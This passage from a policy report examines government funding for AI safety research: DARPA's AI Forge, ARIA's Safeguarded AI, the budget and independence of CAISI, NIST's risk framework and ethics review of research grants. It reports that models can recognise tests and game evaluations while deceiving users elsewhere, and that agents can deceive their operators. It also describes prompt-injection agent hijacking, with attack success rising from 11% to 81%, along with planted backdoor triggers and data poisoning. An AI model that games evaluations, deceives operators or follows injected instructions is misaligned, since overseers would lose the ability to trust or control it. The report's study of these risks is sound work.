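DARPA returned to both subjects two years later in *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers. *AI Forge* does not assess the two earlier programmes by name, but the unsolved problems it describes suggest how far those programmes' methods fall short today.

According to DARPA, many interpretability methods can show that a feature of the data mattered to a decision, but not what inside the model caused it. They also depend on experts who analyse one model at a time, so they don't keep up as models grow and are used more widely. Automating the work could produce explanations that are fluent but false. This danger is more serious because people in the earlier user studies preferred systems with explanations.

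The attacks have also changed since GARD began with altered images. Attackers can now manipulate the tools an AI agent uses, or probe a system over many steps and adapt to its responses. DARPA considers fixed defences insufficient against such attacks. It is also asking for common measures, realistic test problems and repeatable evaluations of robustness, similar to what Armory offered for an earlier generation of AI. The practice of testing every defence on a shared platform has probably remained more useful than the defences themselves.

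### AI Forge

The US government has launched the programme on interpretability, control and robustness that the AI Action Plan recommended. DARPA and NSF announced it as AI Forge in June 2026, a little over ten months after the plan, with CAISI as a partner. Eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had met that January to agree on the programme's 15 problems, five on each subject.

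| Subject | One of the five problems |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of steps, without seeing inside the model |
| Control | Build tests that predict how an AI agent will perform in use, even if it can recognise a test |
| Adversarial robustness | Keep a model reliable when somebody may have corrupted part of its training data |

In its request for information, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. Computing costs are separate. Ten awards at that limit would cost $15 million, or about 2% of what the Defense Department spent on AI research in FY 2024. Each team, though, could receive $1.5 million a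 year, more than five times the yearly maximum of an NSF Foundation grant in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

AI Forge differs from DARPA's usual model. Each university may submit one short proposal per round, on one problem. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects the proposals, and a governing council invites some teams to present their ideas and then picks the winners. The winners demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months. They work on different problems, so they might not compete directly with each other.

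The projects are short because AI is advancing quickly. At METR's faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task AI can complete would double about 3.3 times during a 12-month project and about 13.3 times during a four-year programme such as Explainable AI. DARPA also plans to update the list of problems every six months. But a year is too short to train a doctoral student, and it leaves little time to recover from a failed experiment.

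DARPA promises university teams access to the newest models and large amounts of computing power. In the first round, teams get this access through the cloud, and applicants estimate the computing time or model credits they need. Credits to use a model may not give interpretability researchers access to its internal workings.

By August 2026 the AI Forge forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first round as closed and the schedule for the next as forthcoming.

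DARPA's other work on AI assurance includes CLARA, whose teams are to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains. They must release their tools as open-source software. Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026* describes another programme, SABER, as classified red-teaming of military AI. Secrecy makes sense if the findings would help an enemy, but it prevents civilian testing bodies from learning from them.

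### Britain's plan for mathematical guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also gives individual directors control of programmes. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and initially had a much more demanding target than either DARPA programme. ARIA wanted numerical safety guarantees for AI like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

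The original plan, as ARIA (2025) described it, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check what other AI systems proposed to do. It needed three things:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions would change them.
- A **specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable. For a power grid, it might be that the AI's plan adds no more than one in a million to the daily chance of a blackout.
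- A **verifier** checks a proof that the plan meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The plan relies on the fact that checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation from its target frequency every second. If x is the deviation, then x² is zero when the grid is on target and positive otherwise, and it falls to (x/2)² = x²/4 each second. The deviation therefore shrinks towards zero from any starting point. A function that proves stability in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it is one kind of "certificate".

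People may be unable to find such a function for a complicated system, but they can train a neural network to search for one. The verifier checks the network's answer, so the network doesn't have to be reliable.

However, the guarantee covers only the world model. If the modellers overlooked a fault and the real deviation grows by 10% a second, x² rises by 21% a second and the grid becomes unstable, even though the proof is still correct for the model.

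ARIA soon accepted weaker forms of evidence. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) widened the plan to include methods that combine adversarial training with probability estimates guaranteed to become correct only in the long run. A user could not be sure how large the error was at any given moment. The change gave ARIA a wider choice of methods but sacrificed some of the certainty that had made the plan distinctive.

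### The change of direction

ARIA set aside £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a non-profit to develop the machine learning part of the plan. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a first phase in which up to five teams would spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications for the main award closed.

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The last four or five leading models had all exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, which meant that many of the abilities ARIA planned to fund would probably arrive soon without its money. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. When a colleague suggested stopping at once, Dalrymple and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

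ARIA's decision to change course was a sensible use of the neglect criterion, and it shows how quickly a directed programme can respond to new evidence. A science agency that had already awarded a three-year grant would have found this much harder. The decision hurt the applicants, who had spent months on proposals that ARIA never judged. Companies may also develop the abilities without making them suitable for safety-critical work.

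In May 2026 the programme director, Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million went to open-source tools that AI agents can use to write software and other designs, along with proofs that these work as specified. ARIA had hoped to persuade countries to allow powerful AI into use only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that the plan changed partly because timely international agreement had become less likely.

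The first use of the tools is cybersecurity. In eight-week cycles, teams build software components with proofs of their main security properties, and a central team of testers tries to break each one. ARIA has reason to expect some success because in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, mathematically verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. Proofs for larger systems used to take too much human labour, which ARIA expects AI to reduce. ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

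The new goal is easier to test, but it addresses a different problem. ARIA originally wanted to prove that advanced AI systems were safe to use. Now it mainly wants to use AI to make other things safer, such as the software that protects power and water systems. A verified firewall could limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but it wouldn't show whether the AI that built it shares its users' goals. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI agents can help ARIA still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

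Dalrymple also expects AI companies to use the tools to train their next models. Feedback from a proof checker is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, not just those in a set of tests. But the training would make the models better at formal reasoning, so this safety programme may also speed up progress in AI capabilities.

### Problems that suit a target

Directed programmes work best when a manager can define success before the work begins and an independent team can check it. Secure software fits well because testers can check whether they can break a component. Much AI safety research fits poorly because a measured improvement may not reflect a real one. For instance, a manager could pay teams to reduce how often a model deceives its users in tests, but a model that recognises tests could meet the target and still deceive users as often elsewhere. DARPA acknowledges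 that capable agents can "game" evaluations in this way.

Even AI Forge's problems are open questions with no numerical targets. Not setting targets is honest, because nobody knows what score would show that people can control an advanced AI system. But it means the governing council has little to hold a team to at the end of its 12 months, so the awards may work more like large, short grants.

Funders can sometimes create a measurable target by planting a fault in a model. In one Explainable AI project, researchers at Carnegie Mellon worked with TrojAI, an intelligence research programme on image classifiers with hidden faults that make them fail when a particular trigger appears. The evaluators know which classifiers are faulty, so they can count how many a method finds. As of September 2020, a person using an explanation tool did better than automated systems did alone. A funder could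 test methods for finding hidden goals in language models the same way, though a goal that arises by accident may be harder to find than a planted one.

### What defence money supports

DARPA justifies AI Forge with the public-good argument that companies neglect this research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Much of the research would be equally useful to civilians. AI Forge covers models that learn the wrong goal in training, agents that deceive their operators, and rare but catastrophic failures, all of which also concern AI safety researchers outside defence.

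Military needs still shape the questions. One of the 15 problems concerns systems that keep learning while in use, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them bad data. DARPA "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A university can therefore win money to make such systems safer, but a study of whether the armed forces should use them at all would be a poor fit. DARPA also wants several of the control methods to work without making missions less effective, so a cautious method that often paused the system might lose to a faster and riskier one. None of the problems deals with AI's effects on jobs, or with chatbots and distressed users.

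Companies have influence too. They helped agree on the problems, and DARPA's programme page, *AI Forge*, offers them a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. Their knowledge should make the research more practical, and university teams need their models. But if these companies later have to pass tests developed through AI Forge, they will have helped decide what the tests measure.

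## Funding a government body to test AI and write standards

Researchers on a grant or a DARPA contract can invent a test for AI models, but someone then has to update it and run it on each new model. That job falls mainly to CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK. NIST also writes voluntary guidelines that companies and public agencies can use to check their own AI systems.

### What testers do

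Suppose a testing body wants to know whether an AI agent could help a beginner break into a computer network. The staff first decide what would count as dangerous help and build a practice network with known weaknesses. They give the agent the tools a real attacker would have, because a model that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. Then they run each task many times. An agent that breaks in on 10% of its attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that it can't break in. Finally, they compare the results with those of human experts and earlier models.

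In January 2025, CAISI's staff gave an example of an old test that made an AI agent seem much safer than it was. They studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. The strongest attack in an existing public test worked 11% of the time against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time.

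Testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI did this in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that agents running on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. Testers can also pay to use a closed model once it is on sale, but they need the developer's cooperation to test it before release, when problems are easier to fix. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to cooperate, and the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

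Publishing the test methods lets companies and other governments repeat the tests and find mistakes in them. But if the questions are published too, developers can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. A testing body can reduce this problem by publishing its methods and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

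NIST is not a regulator, and nobody has to follow its guidelines on AI. The best known of these is the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023 after Congress had ordered it to write one. The framework divides the work of an organisation that builds or uses AI into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, what rules staff must follow and who can switch a system off.
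- **Map:** describe what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test how likely and how serious those harms are.
- **Manage:** decide what to do about them, which may mean not using the system, and keep watching after it goes into use.

Governing continues through the other three, and an organisation repeats the cycle when the system or its use changes.

For example, a county might want a chatbot to answer questions about food benefits. Under "govern", the county makes one official responsible for the chatbot and gives her the power to shut it down. Under "map", her staff note that a wrong answer could make a family miss a deadline and lose a month's food money, and that a fifth of callers speak Spanish. Under "measure", they try the chatbot on 500 old questions whose answers they know. It answers 376 of the 400 English questions correctly (94%) but only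 70 of the 100 Spanish ones (70%), a gap that would be easy to miss in the overall score of 446 correct answers (89%). Under "manage", the county offers the chatbot in English only, sends Spanish speakers to a person, and checks a sample of answers every month.

The mapping mattered here because staff who had not thought about Spanish speakers would have had no reason to split the results. But the framework has no pass mark, so the county cannot use it to decide whether 94% is good enough. NIST also issues no certificate, so a company can claim to follow the framework after months of testing or after filling in some forms. This makes the framework's influence hard to judge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 25 other organisations cited its "widespread adoption" when they asked House appropriators for more NIST money, but a count of adopters would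 not measure how many systems became safer.

A voluntary guideline can also gain legal force through decisions that NIST doesn't control. A government buyer can write it into a contract, and Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that followed NIST's framework.

The framework's usefulness depends on the tests available for its third function. The county could check its chatbot against known answers, but a company has no such answers to check whether its newest agent would deceive users. Finding a way to measure that is a research problem, and CAISI exists largely to work on these harder tests.

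### CAISI's budget

The Biden administration set up CAISI in November 2023, within days of the President's executive order on AI, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. A House bill would rename it a third time, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The body has been renamed, but its funding has changed much less. The table lists the amounts that Congress and the executive branch have provided or considered. The history up to 2025 comes from Egan and colleagues.

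| Step | Amount for CAISI | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| FY 2024 appropriation | up to $10 million | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund, July 2024 | $10 million | An award that NIST usually has to repay |
| FY 2025 full-year continuing resolution | $10 million, by implication | Enacted |
| Senate proposal for FY 2026 | $6 million | Replaced in the final deal |
| FY 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million, with at least $55 million for AI across NIST | Enacted |
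| President's request for FY 2027 | $28 million, up from $11 million | Awaiting Congress |
| House authorization bill, June 2026 | $20 million a year for FY 2027 to FY 2032 | Approved in committee |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

The 2024 award was closer to a loan than a doubling of the budget. The Technology Modernization Fund pays for upgrades to government computer systems, and agencies usually have five years to repay the money in full. By November 2025, the fund had transferred almost 60% of the $10 million to NIST, and NIST had repaid 20%. If both percentages refer to the full award, the centre was about $4 million better off. Egan and colleagues could not establish which account the repayments came from. If NIST took them from the centre's appropriation, part of the $10 million that Congress provided for testing went toward paying off an earlier year's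 expenses.

Congress has kept the same $10 million ceiling for three years in a row. The FY 2026 language, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, applies that ceiling to AI "research, standards, and testing" combined.

### The proposals for FY 2027

President Trump's request would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million, but total funding for NIST's laboratories would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Laboratory funding outside CAISI would drop by about $132 million, or 16%. NIST plans to protect AI, quantum science, biotechnology, communications, cybersecurity and its measurement services, so the cuts would fall hardest on its other work.

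This also matters for AI testing, because CAISI can call on specialists elsewhere in NIST. The agency wants the centre to lead American tests for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats, analyse the best Chinese models and their weaknesses, and assess how fast AI is advancing. Borrowing a NIST chemist for two months would be cheaper than hiring one. The planned protection of biotechnology and cybersecurity reduces this problem but does not cover every speciality a tester might need.

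The House bill would leave the laboratories $119 million below FY 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for all of NIST, compared with $1.18 billion in FY 2026 excluding local projects. Neither summary gives an amount for CAISI.

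If Congress extends the current continuing resolution to 19 March 2027, CAISI will have only about six months left in the fiscal year to hire the people any funding increase was meant to pay for.

The House authorization bill would give CAISI a basis in law. One administration created the centre and, without that basis, another could close it. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to advance the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Members of both parties backed it, but almost nobody defended its funding level of $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and offered the $100 million amendment. He withdrew it after the chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the amount before the bill went further.

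Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew what CAISI needed. The $20 million was also $8 million less than the President had requested for the centre's first year under the bill. Appropriators can exceed an authorized amount, but a low one gives opponents an argument for spending less. The same day, the committee approved several other bills that would give NIST more work, including programmes to track flaws in AI systems and to help developers document their models. Obernolte is also drafting a broader AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would combine a legal basis for CAISI with safety provisions for the most advanced models and limits on state AI laws. The limits on state laws are much more contentious than the centre, so combining them could make CAISI's future depend on the outcome of that dispute.

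### Closer to the White House

By November 2026, CAISI had more pressing problems than its budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

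The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has also done the job since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. A test showing that an American model could help make a biological weapon would be awkward for an administration that wants the world to buy American AI. NIST's reputation depends on its technical neutrality, and ARI called the agency "trusted and impartial" in its letter. Companies may share less with testers they suspect of serving a political purpose, and foreign governments may stop relying on the results.

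Others think the arrangement could help CAISI, which few senior officials had noticed, by bringing it attention and perhaps more money. President Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. If CAISI's testers found something alarming in an unreleased model, they could alert the White House directly, which would be faster than sending a report up through NIST and the Department of Commerce.

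The order of events does not fully support either view. CAISI had stopped publishing by August, apparently before anyone asked its staff to report to the White House, so the new arrangement is unlikely to be the original cause. The lack of a permanent director could explain much of the silence, because someone has to approve a report that a large company will dislike. The President's request for the increase to $28 million also came earlier, in April.

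The purpose of that increase is a stronger reason for concern about the centre's independence than its reporting line. In its budget slides, NIST lists testing among the centre's tasks, but it also wants the centre to speed up the worldwide adoption of American AI and help the country dominate the market. Testing can support those commercial aims, since buyers like products that have passed a credible test, but the two conflict when an American model fails. Congress addressed a similar conflict in 1996, when it removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission because it was at odds with enforcing safety.

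The testers may also have gained influence and lost independence at the same time. By briefing officials in private, they may change important decisions while the public cannot find out what they discovered. Resuming publication would be the clearest evidence against the critics, particularly if the published results included unwelcome findings about American models. A law could require publication, with exceptions for trade secrets and for details that would help somebody cause harm.

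### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest comparison. Britain founded it in 2023 as a task force with an initial £100 million, and it then became the AI Safety Institute. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. The American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's, and most of the companies whose models need testing are American.

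| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | up to $10 million in FY 2026 | about $80 million |
| Staff | fewer than 30 on $10 million, at CNAS's cost per employee | more than 100 technical staff by 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Published work | Model evaluations and testing methods, until it stopped in 2026 | Model evaluations, free testing software and a 2025 report on trends in AI |

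Funding explains some of the difference in output. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, software for building and running tests on AI models, which anyone can use and change for free. Writing and maintaining such software for outsiders takes programmers whom a very small centre would need for its own tests. The British institute can also afford to fund outside research, which it does through the Alignment Project.

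The British institute is no more independent in law than CAISI. Both belong to government departments, and ministers have changed the British remit too. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the British institute has had more continuity, so developers deal with the same organisation from one model to the next. This matters because testers learn how a company's systems work, and because a director who leaves after a few days or months takes his contacts with the company with him.

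The US has two reasons to pay for its own tests of AI models, even though Britain already tests them. It holds secrets about nuclear and biological weapons that it will not share in full even with allies, and American law governs the largest developers, so Britain could do little if they refused to cooperate. The public-good argument still applies between countries, because a measurement of a model's ability to break into computers is equally useful to both governments. Britain pays most of the cost, and American citizens share the benefit. The two governments could sensibly divide the work and avoid testing the same model for the same ability.

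### What extra money would buy

Egan and colleagues estimate that CAISI would need $59.2 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. This includes $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. They assume a salary of $190,000, close to the normal federal maximum, plus 80% for benefits and overheads, for a total of $342,000 per employee.

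Of the 100 staff, 35 would study particular threats: ten would specialise in cyberattacks, ten in biology, ten in Chinese Communist Party influence on AI models and five in other international threats. Another 20 would be evaluation and AI scientists, ten would handle information security, and ten would deal with companies and other governments. The remaining 25 would cover leadership, operations, legal work and other jobs. The staffing breakdown does not mention loss of human control over AI, though the 20 scientists could work on it.

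The next table divides the other proposed budgets in the same proportions.

| Yearly budget | Staff | Contracts, grants, events and travel | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (FY 2026 ceiling) | 17 | $3.4 million | $0.8 million |
| $20 million (House bill) | 34 | $6.8 million | $1.7 million |
| $28 million (President's request) | 47 | $9.5 million | $2.4 million |
| $59.2 million (CNAS plan) | 100 | $20.0 million | $5.0 million |
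| $100 million (withdrawn amendment) | 169 | $33.8 million | $8.4 million |

With $10 million, CAISI would have fewer than two biologists, so it could hardly run a serious biological test while one was on leave. A small centre does better to choose two or three subjects and leave the rest to others. The President's request of $28 million would pay for about 47 people, enough for a small team on each of the main threats. The extra $18 million would therefore probably improve the centre's work more than the same amount added to an already large budget.

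The $5 million computing budget may be the weakest part of CNAS's plan. If one attempt at a long task costs $50 in computing, running 100 tasks 20 times each costs $100,000 for one model and one kind of danger. Testing ten models a year for five dangers would use the whole budget. Longer tasks would cost more, and AI agents are taking on longer tasks every few months. Developers could make up the difference with free credits, but testers would then depend on them for computing as well as access.

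Hiring also limits CAISI. The leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times $190,000, so CAISI has to attract people who want to work in government or see new models early. The halt in publishing makes the job less attractive to researchers whose careers depend on published work, and the departures of 2026 probably made hiring harder. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too because nobody knew the right number. If the cap were tight, a larger appropriation would go mostly to contractors.

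Hiring contractors can be a good use of the money. A biological test may need a secure laboratory for a few weeks, and it would be wasteful for CAISI to build its own. But a contractor might also work for AI companies, and CAISI needs enough experts on staff to notice when a contractor's test is poor.

### What money cannot buy

More staff would not give CAISI the right to see an unreleased model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety agency, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets binding national standards. It can test a car already on sale without the manufacturer's consent. Apart from setting binding standards, CAISI can do roughly the same with a publicly available model, but a developer may run a more capable model privately for months before anyone outside can try it. A company can also change its model the day after a test, which is much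 harder to do with a car.

In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check what they do. CAISI is an obvious candidate to do the checking. With $28 million, it could compare the companies' public promises with their published reports, but it would need their consent to see internal logs or incident records.

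Egan and colleagues describe another body that depended on consent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together up to 20 officials and company experts to investigate serious cyberattacks. After Chinese hackers broke into US government email through Microsoft's systems in 2023, Microsoft published an incorrect account of how they had done it. In its report the following spring, the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by the company. This was a success for a part-time panel with no power to demand evidence. But when the board later investigated Chinese intrusions into telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information. The board had completed three major investigations since 2021 by the time the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

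One proposal would create a full-time AI review board that can subpoena companies, and would give legal protection to companies that cooperate. Under the same proposal, Congress would protect employees who report dangers to the government. Protecting these employees would cost little, and it could give CAISI information that no test would reveal, such as a warning that a company had ignored its own test results.

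Developers have fair objections to compulsory testing. A leak from a government tester could expose a company's most valuable secrets to a competitor or a foreign spy, and CAISI would have to protect those secrets on a small budget. The science of testing is also immature. If the law had required agents to pass the old hijacking test, an agent could have passed even though a better attack hijacked it four times out of five. A power to examine models and publish the results is therefore easier to defend today than a power to block a release based on a test score.

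Compulsory powers would also make CAISI's independence much more important. While testing is voluntary, a company that suspects political interference can stop cooperating. If testing were compulsory and the centre's staff reported informally to the White House, an administration could use the tests to reward its friends and punish its critics. A law that grants access would need to specify who appoints and dismisses the director, who decides what to test, and when the results become public.

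The government has some leverage even without a law requiring AI developers to allow testing, because it is a large customer. An agency can make testing a condition of buying an AI system, and a company that wants the sale has a reason to accept. This would do little about models that developers keep for their own research, which testers currently have the least information about.

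## Risk review as a condition of a research grant

A government can set conditions on research grants, much as it can when it buys AI. It can withhold the money until applicants explain how their project might cause harm and what they will do about it. This requirement could affect far more research than a safety programme does, since safety probably receives less than a tenth of federal AI research money.

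A review of this kind usually has five steps:

1. Applicants submit a statement of risks with their proposal.
2. A panel reads it, separately from the reviewers who judge the science.
3. The panel asks for changes if the plans to reduce the risks are too weak.
4. The funder releases the money, or refuses to.
5. Somebody checks later whether the researchers did what they promised.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

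The main test of risk review as a condition of AI research grants began at Stanford University in 2020. American universities already had ethics boards, but federal rules direct those boards to protect study participants and not to consider how society might later use the results. Many AI projects therefore got no ethics review. Stanford set up a new faculty panel, the Ethics and Society Review, and the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed to release its grants only after the panel had completed its review.

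*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Applicants wrote a page or more on the risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to propose principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and show how their own design applied them. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

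HAI judged scientific merit first and sent the panel only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two panellists, one from a related field and one from a different discipline, read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the proposals with the worst scores. It passed 25 of the 41 projects with comments and asked the other 16, including all six large grants, to respond before it would recommend them. It eventually supported every project.

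One of the large grants was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whose data the tutors would learn from. It also asked whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out, which would be a form of misalignment. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the tutors on diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity.

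The panel got a weaker commitment from a project on sensing stress at work, a technology that employers or repressive governments could use for surveillance. The researchers explained how they would protect data during the study but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel settled for their promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, which wouldn't stop a company from copying the method without those features.

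### How much the review changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants and got replies from 23 projects. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, compared with 67% of those whom the panel had asked to revise. The gap is small, so writing the statement and reading the comments may have mattered more than the demand for revisions. One engineer described spending two hours thinking up bad uses of the technology so that the panel wouldn't embarrass the team.

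The 58% figure is uncertain. The share could be anywhere from about 38% to about 72%, depending on how many of the 12 projects that didn't reply had changed. The survey also left out the six large grants, whose holders all had to respond to the panel. Nobody had recorded the researchers' views beforehand, and a few of them had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of the review.

The word "influenced" can also cover very small effects. In interviews covering 15 of the projects, only four researchers could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work but were too early in their projects to say how. The researchers also had a self-interested reason to like the process, since 73% of those surveyed thought it made public criticism of their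 project less likely.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter that the review's organisers helped write (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but the letter includes no figures on the changes that followed. Nobody appears to have published a study of outcomes since the first one. A funder could run a good one fairly cheaply by sending a random half of its winning proposals through the review, then having outsiders compare all the projects a year later without knowing which had been reviewed.

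The letter includes one case that matters for safety, in which researchers planned to build software that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic. While writing their statement, they realised that somebody could use the software to find poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel urged them to do more. After consulting federal officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the panel for help. The organisers then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

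### NSF's unfinished version

Congress has ordered NSF to require something similar in its own grants. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act (in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*) gave the agency until 9 August 2024 to require applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where they apply. Applicants may describe foreseeable harms and ways to reduce them, or state that none are apparent. NSF must evaluate the answers but can decide how much they count.

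On 27 August 2024, after the deadline, the National Science Foundation (NSF) was still asking the public how to carry out the section. Stanford HAI suggested that the "broader impacts" part of each proposal include a question about possible harm, and that existing panels add one or two reviewers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that applicants have little reason to volunteer such risks because funders' criteria mostly concern benefits. According to UCSF, a University of California campus, NSF later postponed its next guide for applicants while OMB revised the government's grant rules. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited comment on a draft replacement in June 2026 and promised, in general terms, to include changes required by law.

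### Horizon Europe

The European Union reviews the ethics of every project that its main research programme, Horizon Europe, is about to fund. The form has a heading for AI. In the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Ethics Issues table* (2026), applicants have to state whether they will develop, deploy or use AI, and whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) has more detailed questions:

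- Could the system stigmatise people or discriminate against them?
- Does it replace or influence human decisions, for example on health or rights?
- Could it harm society or the environment, through its intended use or a plausible alternative one?
- Does it raise other problems, such as deceptive or addictive AI?

Applicants who answer yes to the second question must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision. Those who answer yes to the third must justify the need for the technology and plan for the risks during the research and after the technology goes into use. A separate heading covers the misuse of results.

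Scientific reviewers first judge whether the AI is technically robust, and the ethics experts take that judgement into account, as Karatzas (2022) explained in a presentation on the programme. The Commission then screens the proposals with help from independent ethics experts. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, two or more outside experts screened each proposal, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

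Projects with "serious or complex" issues go on to a fuller assessment. The European Commission's (2022) general criteria for such issues include a potential for significant harm and grave doubts about the researchers' ability to control the risks. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the experts can clear the project, add requirements to the grant agreement, ask for more information or, after a second assessment, refuse clearance. The Commission can't fund a project without clearance, whereas Stanford's panel could only recommend that HAI turn one down. The applicants' own statement also becomes part of the grant agreement, so the Commission can later audit whether they kept their promises.

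The Commission's guidance describes some designs as "inherently problematic", including AI that deceives or manipulates people. This could cause difficulties for safety researchers, who sometimes deliberately train a model to deceive in order to test ways of detecting it. The guidance allows applicants to explain how they will contain such risks, but reviewers would need to understand why the model is being trained to deceive.

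### Dangerous biology as a precedent

The US government has attached risk reviews to biological research for much longer. In 2024 it combined its policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 on research that could be misused and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger abilities. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research of this kind and led to a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices from May and June 2025 on carrying out the order.

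OSTP approved the replacement on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a review of research that could produce one of seven results and seriously harm society. The results include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Agencies may not fund work that clearly meets the definition of dangerous research. If work might meet the definition, a national review body must establish that it doesn't before agencies may fund it.

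Earlier rules relied more on lists of organisms, which are easy to apply but can miss new ones. The new definition covers new organisms but leaves more to judgement, so the policy limits it to outcomes that experts would consider more than a remote possibility. An AI funder would also have to choose between listing dangerous topics and describing dangerous results. Describing results would be harder in AI than in biology, because a general improvement to a model can also make it better at harmful tasks.

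The policy divides the work among several parties:

- **Researchers** declare in writing whether their project could be dangerous. If it unexpectedly may meet the full definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.
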